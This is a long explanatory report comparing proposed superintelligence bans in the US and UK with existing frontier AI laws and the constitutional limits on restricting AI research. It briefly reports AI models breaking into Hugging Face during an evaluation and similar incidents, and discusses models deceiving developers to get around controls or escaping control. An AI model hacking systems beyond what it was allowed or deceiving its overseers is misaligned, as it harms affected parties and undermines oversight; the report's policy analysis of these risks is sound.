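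Judges would find this definition easier to apply than the American one, because they know what the police and the army are for and would not have to rank a machine against people in dozens of fields. Its weak point is a verb like "circumvent". Fraudsters get around the police every day with ordinary software, so the definition's reach would depend largely on how serious the damage to national security had to be.

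Most of the draft deals with "precursors" to superintelligence, which fall into three groups:

- Resources are measurable inputs, above all computing capacity. The largest suppliers would have to keep a register of their customers and report to the Home Secretary how much capacity each big customer had.
- Skills are four abilities that an AI system can exercise with little or no human direction: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other dangerous technology. Developers would have to take precautions against improving these skills, for example by filtering training data.
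- Accelerants are research goals that would make superintelligence much more likely. The draft names one, automated AI research and development, and makes it a crime to work on it intentionally.

Under the draft, ministers would monitor who obtained computing capacity, but the draft sets no fixed limit on how much a developer could use in training.

Under section 7, the main offence would be to intentionally do something designed to develop superintelligence or make its development easier, or to recklessly risk doing so. Work designed to materially improve one of the four skills counts as making it easier. An improvement is material if an expert would see a meaningful increase in the system's ability. Defendants accused of intentional work could not plead that it was meant to do good, or that it was "an adjunct to research for other purposes".

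That last provision is very unusual for a law that affects science. Safety researchers sometimes train a model to misbehave on purpose to study the misbehaviour and learn to detect it. A team that trained a model to hack for this purpose would apparently commit the offence, and its good intentions would be no defence.

The maximum sentence for an individual would be life imprisonment. Companies could be fined £18 million or 10% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. After a conviction, the court would have to confiscate the relevant models, code, hardware and research records, and normally destroy them.

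The draft would also apply to work that people direct from Britain on computers abroad, if a substantial part of the technical or organisational steps takes place in Britain. It would still cover Google DeepMind if the company ran a model in an American data centre while its London staff designed the training.

The draft has other problems. The penalty for ignoring the required precautions refers to the wrong subsection, which places a duty on the Home Secretary and creates no offence. A parliamentary lawyer could correct that in minutes. A reluctant Home Secretary would be harder to deal with, because the lists of skills and accelerants take effect only when the minister makes regulations, and the draft sets no deadline for them.

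The Home Secretary would also have to seek a treaty that prohibits superintelligence worldwide and hold or co-host a ministerial meeting on the subject twice a year. These duties are probably the easiest part of the bill for a government to adopt without the rest.

### The British bill's progress

The government does not support the bill. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported on the day Sobel presented the bill that ministers were exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). A larger group of over 125 parliamentarians, which Sobel says he has joined, supports ControlAI's call for binding regulation of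 the most powerful AI. A politician can support that call without wanting a ban.

The bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, was listed for 13 November. It is unclear whether the Commons reached it, and news outlets do not seem to have reported a debate. The Commons sets aside only a few Fridays each session for private members' bills, which are bills from MPs outside the government. Most never get a full debate, and if time runs out, a single MP can block a bill for the day by objecting. Without government support, Sobel's bill has very little chance of becoming law.

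Burnham has since moved closer to Sobel's view of the danger. Around the start of December he told a committee of MPs that AI which improves itself without human direction would be a "tipping point". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists the four "guardrails" he wants other countries to accept, which concern human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. Burnham fears much the same research that Sobel's bill would outlaw as an accelerant, but he is asking companies to be transparent about it and has not proposed a ban.

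### How the bills would treat three projects

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the day Sanders announced his bill. Axios reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. Under the early American definition, a prosecutor could have used his statement as evidence in court. Under the definition in the bill as introduced, the prosecutor would have to show that Astra beats people in most domains, and the two sides would argue about which domains to count. Astra is probably not superintelligence under that test. But training it almost certainly took more than 10^25 operations, so the pause would stop OpenAI from training it further, though customers could keep using it.

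Astra probably falls outside the British definition too. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, and MeriTalk describes similar incidents with models from Anthropic and Meta, but getting past a company's defences is a long way from making the army or the police ineffective. OpenAI's staff in Britain could still commit the section 7 offence if they deliberately trained the company's next model to be better at hacking without human direction, even to help customers find weaknesses in their own systems.

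The bills differ most over a narrow system that excels at cyberattacks but is useless at everything else. In America, it would not meet the first test, which compares it with people, because it beats them in only one domain. It might meet the second test if it could bring down the federal government by itself, but causing blackouts or stealing secrets would not be enough. If its developers trained it with fewer than 10^25 operations, the pause would not apply either. The precursor characteristics might still cover it, depending on the full list.

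Under the British draft, the same system could count as superintelligence, although hardly any computer scientist would call it that. It would qualify if it could seriously damage national security by disabling the networks that the armed forces or intelligence services depend on. Even a weaker version would have one of the four precursor skills. The draft binds the Crown, so Britain's own intelligence services would apparently have to stop building such tools too.

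The third project is small. A university team writes a program that proposes changes to its own learning method, tests each change on a small model and keeps the ones that help. Computer scientists have done research like this for years. The American pause would not affect the team, which might use a ten-thousandth of the threshold, and neither would the ban on superintelligence. The precursor characteristics could, because the team's program modifies its own functions and automates a little AI research. If the bill bans every system with those characteristics, whatever its size, the project would be illegal. If the characteristics are only warning signs, or apply only to advanced systems, the team could continue.

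The British draft is much clearer about this project. The team wants an AI system to design and test training methods, which is automated AI research. The offence applies, whatever the model's size, if the system works with "material autonomy", meaning it influences the methods and no person has approved them before each important stage. The team could stay within the law by having a researcher approve each round of changes, but that would defeat much of the purpose of the research. Otherwise its members would risk the same maximum sentence as someone who built a superintelligence.

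An AGI that poses no threat to the state, and is no better than people in most domains, falls outside both bills' definitions of superintelligence. But AI research is cognitive work, so an AGI could presumably do it. The system would then have a precursor characteristic under the American bill, and developers who set out to give it that ability would be working on an accelerant under the British one. If the authorities enforced those clauses strictly, both bills would in practice ban AGI as well.

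## What frontier AI laws require and what they leave free

While those bills are pending, developers of frontier models already have legal duties in the European Union, California, China and South Korea, and a New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. These laws mostly require developers to assess their models, publish or report what they find, and report accidents. None requires developers to get permission before a training run. The European Union intervenes earliest, because developers planning to sell there must notify the European Commission before a very large run begins. China has the strictest controls on release.

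### How a model crosses the European threshold

The EU's AI Act has two sets of duties for general-purpose models, and the lighter set applies at a relatively low level of training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training takes more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A chess program trained with ten times as much compute would not count, because it can only play chess. Article 53, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, provide information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

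The heavier set of obligations applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm that only the most capable models pose. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", and the Act presumes that it does once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

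The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Companies allocate computing power well before they train, so the guidelines call for an estimate of the total before the main run starts. The notice includes this estimate, to two significant figures, and the method used. The company can start training without waiting for a reply.

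The company can use the same notice to argue that its model is an exception. It must supply the evidence, which can include benchmark results or forecasts based on smaller models. It can't rely on its safeguards, because the Commission's view is that a dangerous model with good safeguards still has risks to manage. The duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end on the day it tells the company, and the company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

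The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the guidelines confirm that this level changes over time. A company training a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP in late 2026 might therefore have a good case that its model lacks such capabilities, since it may be well behind the best. Companies that reach the compute threshold must notify the Commission, but some can then be released because their models are less capable than the most advanced ones. A later section covers the larger problem of the erosion of compute thresholds.

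The European rules are more lenient towards people who modify someone else's model than the pause in the American superintelligence bill is. Under the guidelines, a modifier normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The university group in the previous section, which fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on medical notes, used far less than that and could continue its work.

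### What Europe demands of the largest models

Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, in which people deliberately try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
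- protect the model and its hardware from cyberattacks and theft

These duties can begin well before release. Under the guidelines, a model's life cycle starts with the large pre-training run, the main computation that gives the model its general abilities, and includes all of the company's later work on that model. A company therefore can't start a new cycle by fine-tuning the model and changing its name. Small experiments before the main run are not part of the cycle.

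Most companies in this group have signed a code of practice and show that they comply by following it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. A company that doesn't follow the code has to show the Commission that it meets the duties in some other adequate way.

The code contains the closest thing in these laws to a limit on training. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, points out that signatories may proceed with developing a model only if its systemic risks "are determined to be acceptable". But the developer makes that determination, at least initially. The code also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk and has companies test for it, whereas the British superintelligence bill would make deliberate work on that ability a crime.

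### Europe's research exclusions

Three overlapping provisions of the Act leave research free. They are easier to apply to a university than to a company that does research in order to sell products.

Article 2(6) of the AI Act excludes AI systems and models built and put into service solely for scientific work. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market or enters service, except for testing in real-world conditions. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that both exclusions survived the July 2026 amendments. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63), quoted in the guidelines, also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 25* gives the reason for the exclusions, which is that the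 Act should respect freedom of science and not undermine research.

A university that trains a language model to study how these models learn is well within these exclusions, even at 10^24 FLOP. When the Commission set the 10^23 FLOP criterion in its guidelines, it also disregarded several smaller models that academic groups and non-profits had trained purely for research, because it thought the Act was not meant for such models. If the university later supplies its model commercially, the lighter duties could apply, though a free and open-source release would remove some of them.

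The rules are less clear for companies. On a literal reading of Article 3(63), a model still in training is not yet a general-purpose model, so it is odd that its developer must already notify the Commission and assess its risks. The Commission answers that a company planning a large training run knows in advance what it is building, and Article 55 explicitly mentions risks from development. This reasoning probably holds for a model the company means to sell in Europe, but it is much weaker for one the company says it will never release. The Commission's guidelines don't settle the question, because they bind no one outside the Commission and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

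The most important disputed case is internal deployment. A company could use an unreleased model to write code, run experiments and help design the next model, and it could do this for months. The Act never mentions internal deployment by name. Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, argues that the Act covers much of it anyway. His argument has three main steps:

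1. The Act applies to a company that puts an AI system into service, and the definition of that phrase includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union".
2. For a general-purpose model, the Act normally applies only once the company places it on the market. But Recital 97, an explanatory passage, treats a model as placed on the market once its maker builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Developers usually have to do this to use a model internally, because a model needs tools and access to computers before it can do research.
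3. The exclusion for science covers only systems with a "sole purpose" of scientific research. Recital 25 distinguishes this from product-oriented research, and an AI system that helps build the next commercial model is hard to call purely scientific.

Steps one and three seem fairly strong. Step two is weaker because Recital 97 also exempts a model that its maker uses only for internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company could claim that exemption for an internal research assistant. If the assistant does much of the work on the company's next product, the Commission could reply that it is essential to that product. Pistillo, whose paper was an unreviewed preprint, accepts that the question is open.

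European rules on internal deployment may also not cover companies that use their models elsewhere. "Own use in the Union" does not obviously cover engineers in San Francisco using a model on servers in Texas. Pistillo also considers a provision that covers foreign companies when someone uses a system's output in the Union, but it isn't clear that this would cover a model whose only output is research notes for its American maker. The strongest European control over internal deployment would therefore apply to laboratories in Europe, but most frontier training happens elsewhere.

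### Whether the Commission can stop a run

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information and evaluate models. The European Commission's *Article 93* also allows it to ask a provider to comply with its documentation duties, to mitigate a systemic risk after an evaluation has raised serious concern, or to restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

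The article doesn't mention stopping a training run. The Commission could perhaps argue that a pause in training is a mitigation measure. A company would answer that the legislators listed market restrictions and could have listed training restrictions too. The Commission would also need to evaluate the model before it could request mitigation, and the training run might finish first.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with €20 billion in turnover would risk a fine of up to €600 million. For a start-up with $50 million in annual revenue, a €15 million fine would take roughly a third of that revenue.

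### California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Newsom signed it a year after he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the act was the first American state law specifically about the safety of frontier models.

The law classifies developers by training compute and revenue. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations, or has begun training one and intends to pass that threshold. The total includes later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

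When they release a new frontier model, all frontier developers must publish a basic report that includes details such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They also may not retaliate against certain employees who report catastrophic risks.

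Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework has to explain how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it does if so. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain types. These types include a model giving expert help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or escaping its developer's control.

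SB 53 explicitly covers internal deployment. Pistillo quotes its requirement that large developers manage catastrophic risk from "internal use" of their frontier models, and contrasts it with the AI Act, which doesn't mention such use. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of this risk, every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule. California should therefore learn something about models that companies use only internally, provided the companies' assessments are honest and thorough.

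SB 53's duty to report accidents is narrow. Most categories of critical safety incident involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has come true. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if it does so outside a test meant to provoke that behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, and nobody seems to have been hurt. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the break-in. The European definition of a serious incident is easier to meet because it includes serious harm to property.

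Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) notes that the state's Attorney General enforces the law through civil penalties. These penalties apply to large frontier developers and can reach $1 million per violation. A company just above the revenue threshold would risk about 0.2% of its annual revenue for each violation. Smaller frontier developers also have duties under the law but apparently face no fine for ignoring them.

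No state official can use SB 53 to stop a training run. The company writes its own framework, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty if the company breaks a promise it made there. For example, the state could seek a penalty if a company kept training a model after it passed a test for dangerous capabilities, but only if the company had promised to stop at that point.

The law has no long list of research exemptions because its thresholds already exclude most of the research such a list would cover. Sharing a model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as "deployment", so sending an unreleased model to outside testers does not trigger the release report. The law also calls for a public computing cluster, which would give academic researchers more computing power.

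California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would instead have the state approve private bodies to certify that AI models meet safety standards. Certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits. Certification would be voluntary, so a developer could train a model without it and accept more legal risk.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act was much stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a frontier model if the release would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, though it didn't forbid training. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendments replaced most of it with language close to California's, including the 10^26 and $500 million thresholds.

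New York's law still differs from California's in some ways. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the largest developers, which must register with it. Registration appears to be a filing duty rather than a licence. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

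The 2025 version exempted accredited universities for their academic research. Even without this exemption, the law would not cover a university that trains models with fewer than 10^26 operations.

Illinois's SB 315 introduces audits of frontier developers from 2028, which could fix a weakness in California's approach. Without audits, a state that requires a company to follow its own safety framework must rely on incident reports, whistleblowers and the company's own account to find out whether it does. But auditors check a company's conduct against a standard, so even a perfect audit will not stop a dangerous training run that the standard allows.

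### Federal orders and promises

The US government once required companies to report on AI models before training them. Under Executive Order 14110, companies had to tell the Department of Commerce about their current and planned training of models above 10^26 operations, how they protected those models from theft, and the results of safety tests. The threshold was lower, at 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters too.

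President Biden based the reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industries important to national defence. Commerce proposed a regulation in September 2024 to make the reports quarterly, but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order. The order only required disclosure, so a company that reported a planned training run could go ahead with it.

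Trump's June 2026 order, Executive Order 14409, set up the voluntary sharing process described earlier and explicitly rules out mandatory licensing, so a federal agency could not use the order to gradually turn that process into a permit system.

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary too, and no court can enforce it as law. Six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised internal controls and outside auditors. If a company falsely claimed in public to be keeping its promises, the Federal Trade Commission might be able to act under its general power over deceptive business practices, but it would be punishing the false claim rather than the training.

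### China and South Korea

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, contain no compute threshold. Article 2 exempts work not offered to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory can train a model of any size and keep it in-house.

To release a service that could influence public opinion, however, a provider must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, officials test the model's answers, including those on political subjects, and the company waits for their approval before launch. This amounts to licensing on the report's grid, one of the heaviest restraints any of these laws imposes. The requirement exists mostly to control content, and it would do little about an AGI that its developer used only internally.

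The measures also somewhat affect training, because providers must use lawful data and respect copyright and personal information. Penalties mostly come from China's existing laws on cybersecurity and data. Where those laws set no penalty, officials can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend the service.

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. The government's enforcement decree applies the Act's safety duties for the most powerful systems to those trained with at least 10^26 FLOP of cumulative compute that also meet conditions on how advanced the technology is and how serious its risks are. Companies with such systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, prepare to monitor and respond to accidents, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

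Korea's Act lets the ministry order a company to stop or correct a violation. This power is broader than those in most of the laws here, but training a large model does not violate the Act. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), less than a frontier company could spend on computing in a few minutes, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The Act also funds AI research and supports data centres.

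### Where the laws fall on the grid

The grid from the first section separates the activity that a law restrains from the force of the restraint.

| Law or measure | Activity it restrains | How hard |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training and release; internal deployment is disputed | Disclosure and required testing, with power to restrict release afterwards |
| California SB 53 | Internal deployment and release | Disclosure, including of the company's own safety assessments |
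| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Internal deployment and release | Disclosure and registration |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers' safety practices | Audits from 2028 |
| Executive Order 14110, revoked | Training | Disclosure |
| Executive Order 14409 | Release | Voluntary sharing |
| White House Accord | Companies' internal controls | Voluntary |
| China's 2023 measures | Release to the public | Licensing, in practice |
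| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Development and supply of the largest systems | Required risk assessment and reporting |

None of the laws in the table restricts research. Those that apply to training require the developer to provide information or run tests, but they allow the training to continue.

### Four training runs

An example shows how much the thresholds matter. Suppose a large company with several billion dollars in revenue trains one language model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and later another with 3 × 10^26. A start-up with $50 million in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and a university trains one with 10^24. The company and the start-up plan to sell their models in every jurisdiction. The first column assumes that the company hasn't yet trained anything larger, and the Illinois row assumes that the state sets its thresholds roughly where California does.

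| Law or measure | Large company, 4 × 10^25 | Large company, 3 × 10^26 | Start-up, 2 × 10^26 | University, 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systemic-risk duties, unless it wins an exception | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties | None for pure research |
| California SB 53 | None | All duties | Release and incident reports; no safety framework | None |
| New York RAISE Act | None | All duties | Not the duties for large developers | None |
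| Illinois SB 315 | Probably none | Audits from 2028 | Probably no audits | None |
| Executive Order 14110, when in force | None | Reports on planned training | Reports on planned training | None for a language model |
| Order 14409 and the Accord | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| China's 2023 measures | Assessment before public release | Assessment before public release | Assessment before public release | None unless it offers a public service |
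| South Korea's AI Basic Act | No duties for the largest systems | Safety duties, if it meets the decree's other conditions | Safety duties, if it meets the decree's other conditions | None |

The large company's first model took more than 10^25 operations to train, which is Europe's threshold, but fewer than 10^26, which is California's. The company therefore has to notify the European Commission about the model but has no obligations for it under SB 53. If fine-tuning and other later training added more than 6 × 10^25 operations, SB 53 would cover the model too.

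The start-up's training run would take about 140 million chip-hours on the 2024 chips described earlier. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost nearly $280 million, more than five times the company's annual revenue, but investors sometimes fund companies on this scale. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by the following year without selling a product. A company like that could train one of the most powerful models in the world and still not be a "large" developer in California, because the state's definition is based on revenue and excludes investment. The European threshold doesn't have this gap because it doesn't depend on revenue.

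The university pays roughly $1.4 million for its run at the same price, and none of these laws restricts it. If it had trained on DNA sequences instead of language, its compute would have been ten times the lower threshold in Executive Order 14110. But the order addressed its reporting duty to companies, so the university probably would not have had to report.

The timing is clearest for the run at 3 × 10^26, which would take 100,000 of the same chips about 87 days. Say the company commits the chips on 1 March 2027, trains from 1 May to late July, lets its own engineers use the model from August and releases it on 1 November. It must notify the Commission by 15 March. From 1 May the Commission expects it to be assessing the model's systemic risks. By then California also requires it to have published a framework, and from August its summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services should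 cover internal use. Its release reports are due by 1 November, and it can't offer the model to the Chinese public until officials there are satisfied.

If European officials became alarmed in June, they could demand information and try to evaluate the unfinished model, then ask the company to reduce the risks and fine it if it refused. California could enforce whatever the company had promised in its framework. Neither has express power under these laws to make the company stop training the model. If the company decided never to release the model, the Chinese rules would not apply, and the company could argue that most of the European rules no longer applied either.

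## The legal reasons for leaving research alone

Opponents of a ban on AGI research could argue that it restricts speech, violates the freedom of science, is too vague to show what it forbids, or exceeds the legislature's powers. These objections are strong against a ban on publishing ideas but fairly weak against a limit on very large training runs. They also don't rule out all legal limits on research, since governments have restricted several kinds of biological research for decades.

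### Whether AI research counts as speech

The free-speech objection matters most in the United States, where courts can strike down an Act of Congress that violates the First Amendment. It has three premises:

1. Papers and computer code about AI are speech.
2. The government may stop people from publishing such speech only in extreme cases.
3. The danger from AGI is too uncertain to be an extreme case.

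The first premise is well supported for papers, since American courts have long treated scientific writing as protected speech. Its extension to code dates from the 1990s, when the US government required a licence to export strong encryption software and counted posting it online as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued because he wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a doctoral student. He won by two votes to one in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The majority reasoned that programmers write source code, the human-readable form of a program, partly for one another to read. The majority also objected that officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, and that applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

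The Ninth Circuit soon withdrew this opinion to rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place, so the opinion is not binding. The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) still stands. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. Officials had told him he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code, but might need a licence to export the electronic version.

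The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. It pointed to intermediate scrutiny, under which an important government interest can be enough to justify a law, rather than strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and no more restriction of speech than necessary. The government would still have to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural", and the judges accepted that national security can outweigh free speech. They sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

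A more recent decision, the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), gives programmers less protection. The case concerned files that let a 3D printer make a working gun. The judges held that anyone who challenges a restriction on code must first show that their particular use of the code is expressive, and they dismissed the case because the complaint didn't show this. In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether communicative code must meet this extra requirement. New Jersey had until 11 September to respond, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), and it is unclear whether the justices will hear the case. The withdrawal of *Bernstein* left the question open in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, where several of the largest AI developers are based.

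Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, apply the older cases to AI. They expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. They liken weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and read *Bernstein* as denying protection to object code. That reading is doubtful, because the Third Circuit notes that the *Bernstein* judges expressed no opinion on object code. In *Universal v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit treated object code as speech because experienced programmers can read it. But nobody can read a trillion weights that way, so Mark and Scher may still be right that courts won't protect them.

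### When the government can forbid publication

The second premise is strongly supported. American courts presume that an order stopping publication in advance, called a prior restraint, is unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government needed to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Mark and Scher expect courts to apply this standard to any scheme that classifies AI research as secret.

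The government has met the standard at least once, in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). The magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, under which information about the design of nuclear weapons is "born secret", even if a private citizen works it out from public sources. A federal judge in Wisconsin stopped publication because the article might help spread weapons that could destroy everything, including free speech. About six months later, another newspaper printed a letter with much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. No higher court ruled on the judge's reasoning, so *Progressive* is a weak precedent even for nuclear secrets.

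It would be harder to apply to AGI. In 1979 everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb could do. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet shown AI to be comparably destructive. The government could now cite the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, but that did not come close to causing irreparable damage to the nation. The knowledge that might lead to AGI is also spread over thousands of papers, most of which have ordinary uses, so a prosecutor would struggle to show that any particular paper would surely cause a catastrophe.

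The third premise therefore seems right for a general ban on publishing AGI research, but a narrower rule might survive a court challenge. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to teach even peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without proof that the groups were about to attack. Mark and Scher think the case would help the government restrict the release of models that terrorists could use to make biological weapons. They expect judges to find the risk of losing human control over AI more abstract, and so a less persuasive reason for restrictions.

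These are predictions about cases nobody has brought. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher works, presents the paper's revised version, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, as a starting point in a field outside its team's expertise.

### Why a limit on training is easier to defend

A legislature could leave publication alone and restrict what people do with computers. *Corley* is the best guide to how American courts would treat such a law. The defendant had posted a program that decrypted DVDs, in breach of a federal law against distributing such tools. The Second Circuit agreed that the program was speech but upheld the law. It reasoned that a recipe has no effect until someone reads it and decides to follow it, whereas code "can instantly cause a computer to accomplish tasks". The government could therefore restrict the program because of what it did, regardless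 of the ideas it conveyed.

The court used the test for content-neutral rules, a form of intermediate scrutiny. Under this test, the government needs a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and the rule must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. A limit of 10^25 operations should pass more easily than the DVD law did, because it would not stop anyone from publishing. Researchers could still describe a method for building superintelligence, post the code and test it on small models. The Supreme Court has never squarely recognised a constitutional right to carry out experiments.

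Companies would answer that training is a form of expression. In *AI + 1A*, a paper from the advocacy group TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues that developers make protected editorial choices when they select training data, set a model's objectives and design its guardrails. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court compared social media companies' choices about users' posts to the work of an editor. This argument would be strong against a law that told developers which opinions a model may express. According to R Street's *AI, free speech, and America's real advantage over China*, xAI has made a similar claim in a lawsuit against Colorado, saying that an AI law pressures developers to reflect the state's preferred moral views.

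A compute limit applies equally to a socialist model and a libertarian one, so it is hard to describe as a rule about opinions. But companies could also cite a 1983 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, partly because an exemption for the first $100,000 of supplies left only a handful of large papers paying it. A compute threshold also singles out a few large companies and restricts the raw material of their work. Minnesota, however, only wanted revenue, which it could have raised by taxing all businesses, while a legislature that limits training can explain why the largest runs are the most worrying.

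It would need evidence for that explanation. The Sixth Circuit said that the harms must be real and that a regulation must relieve them "in a direct and material way". If developers could build equally dangerous systems just below the threshold, the limit would be less useful and harder to defend in court.

Licensing is riskier than a flat limit because officials decide case by case. Mark and Scher think a licensing scheme for models could survive if it had clear standards, prompt decisions, access to the courts, and a duty on the government to justify each refusal. The encryption rules in *Bernstein* lacked most of these safeguards. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, but after a referral there was no time limit. If Congress passed the American superintelligence bill, the new department would have to write its rules for charters to avoid these failures.

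Disclosure laws are much milder than a compute limit, but in some ways they may be more exposed to free-speech challenges. The First Amendment restricts the government's power to compel speech, and a law that makes a company publish a safety framework does that. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, warn that state disclosure rules may be unconstitutional and call California an early test case. So the First Amendment does not explain why legislators chose disclosure over limits on training.

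### Freedom of science in Europe

European law protects research more directly, but also specifies when a legislature may restrict it. Under Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, scientific research "shall be free of constraint". Article 52 allows restrictions that are set out in law, leave the essence of the right intact, and are necessary and proportionate to an aim in the general interest. Article 3 prohibits the reproductive cloning of human beings, so the Charter's drafters clearly thought free research was compatible with some bans. The Charter binds EU institutions, but it binds member states only when they implement EU law.

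Article 5(3) of the German Basic Law looks stronger because it declares research free and contains no clause that lets ordinary statutes limit it. Parliament can therefore restrict research only to protect other constitutional values, such as life, health or human dignity. In practice, this has left parliament plenty of room to restrict research. The Embryo Protection Act of 1990, for example, forbids scientists to use human embryos for research and punishes human cloning with up to five years in prison.

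A 2010 judgment on genetically modified crops is probably a better guide to how German judges would treat AGI. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld strict rules on growing these crops, including a public register of fields and liability for contaminating a neighbour's harvest. The judges accepted that the rules burdened scientists who ran field trials, but held that parliament could act before researchers had settled how dangerous the technology was. German judges might therefore accept a precautionary limit on AGI research with less evidence than American judges would want.

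The limit would still have to be proportionate. An example is the university team from the earlier section on the bills, whose small program proposes changes to its own learning method. To ban that project, the German government would have to explain how an experiment at a ten-thousandth of the American bill's threshold endangers anyone's life, and why a milder rule, such as a duty to report results, would not be enough. It could justify a limit on the largest training runs much more easily, since few scientists need them and the resulting models could do more harm.

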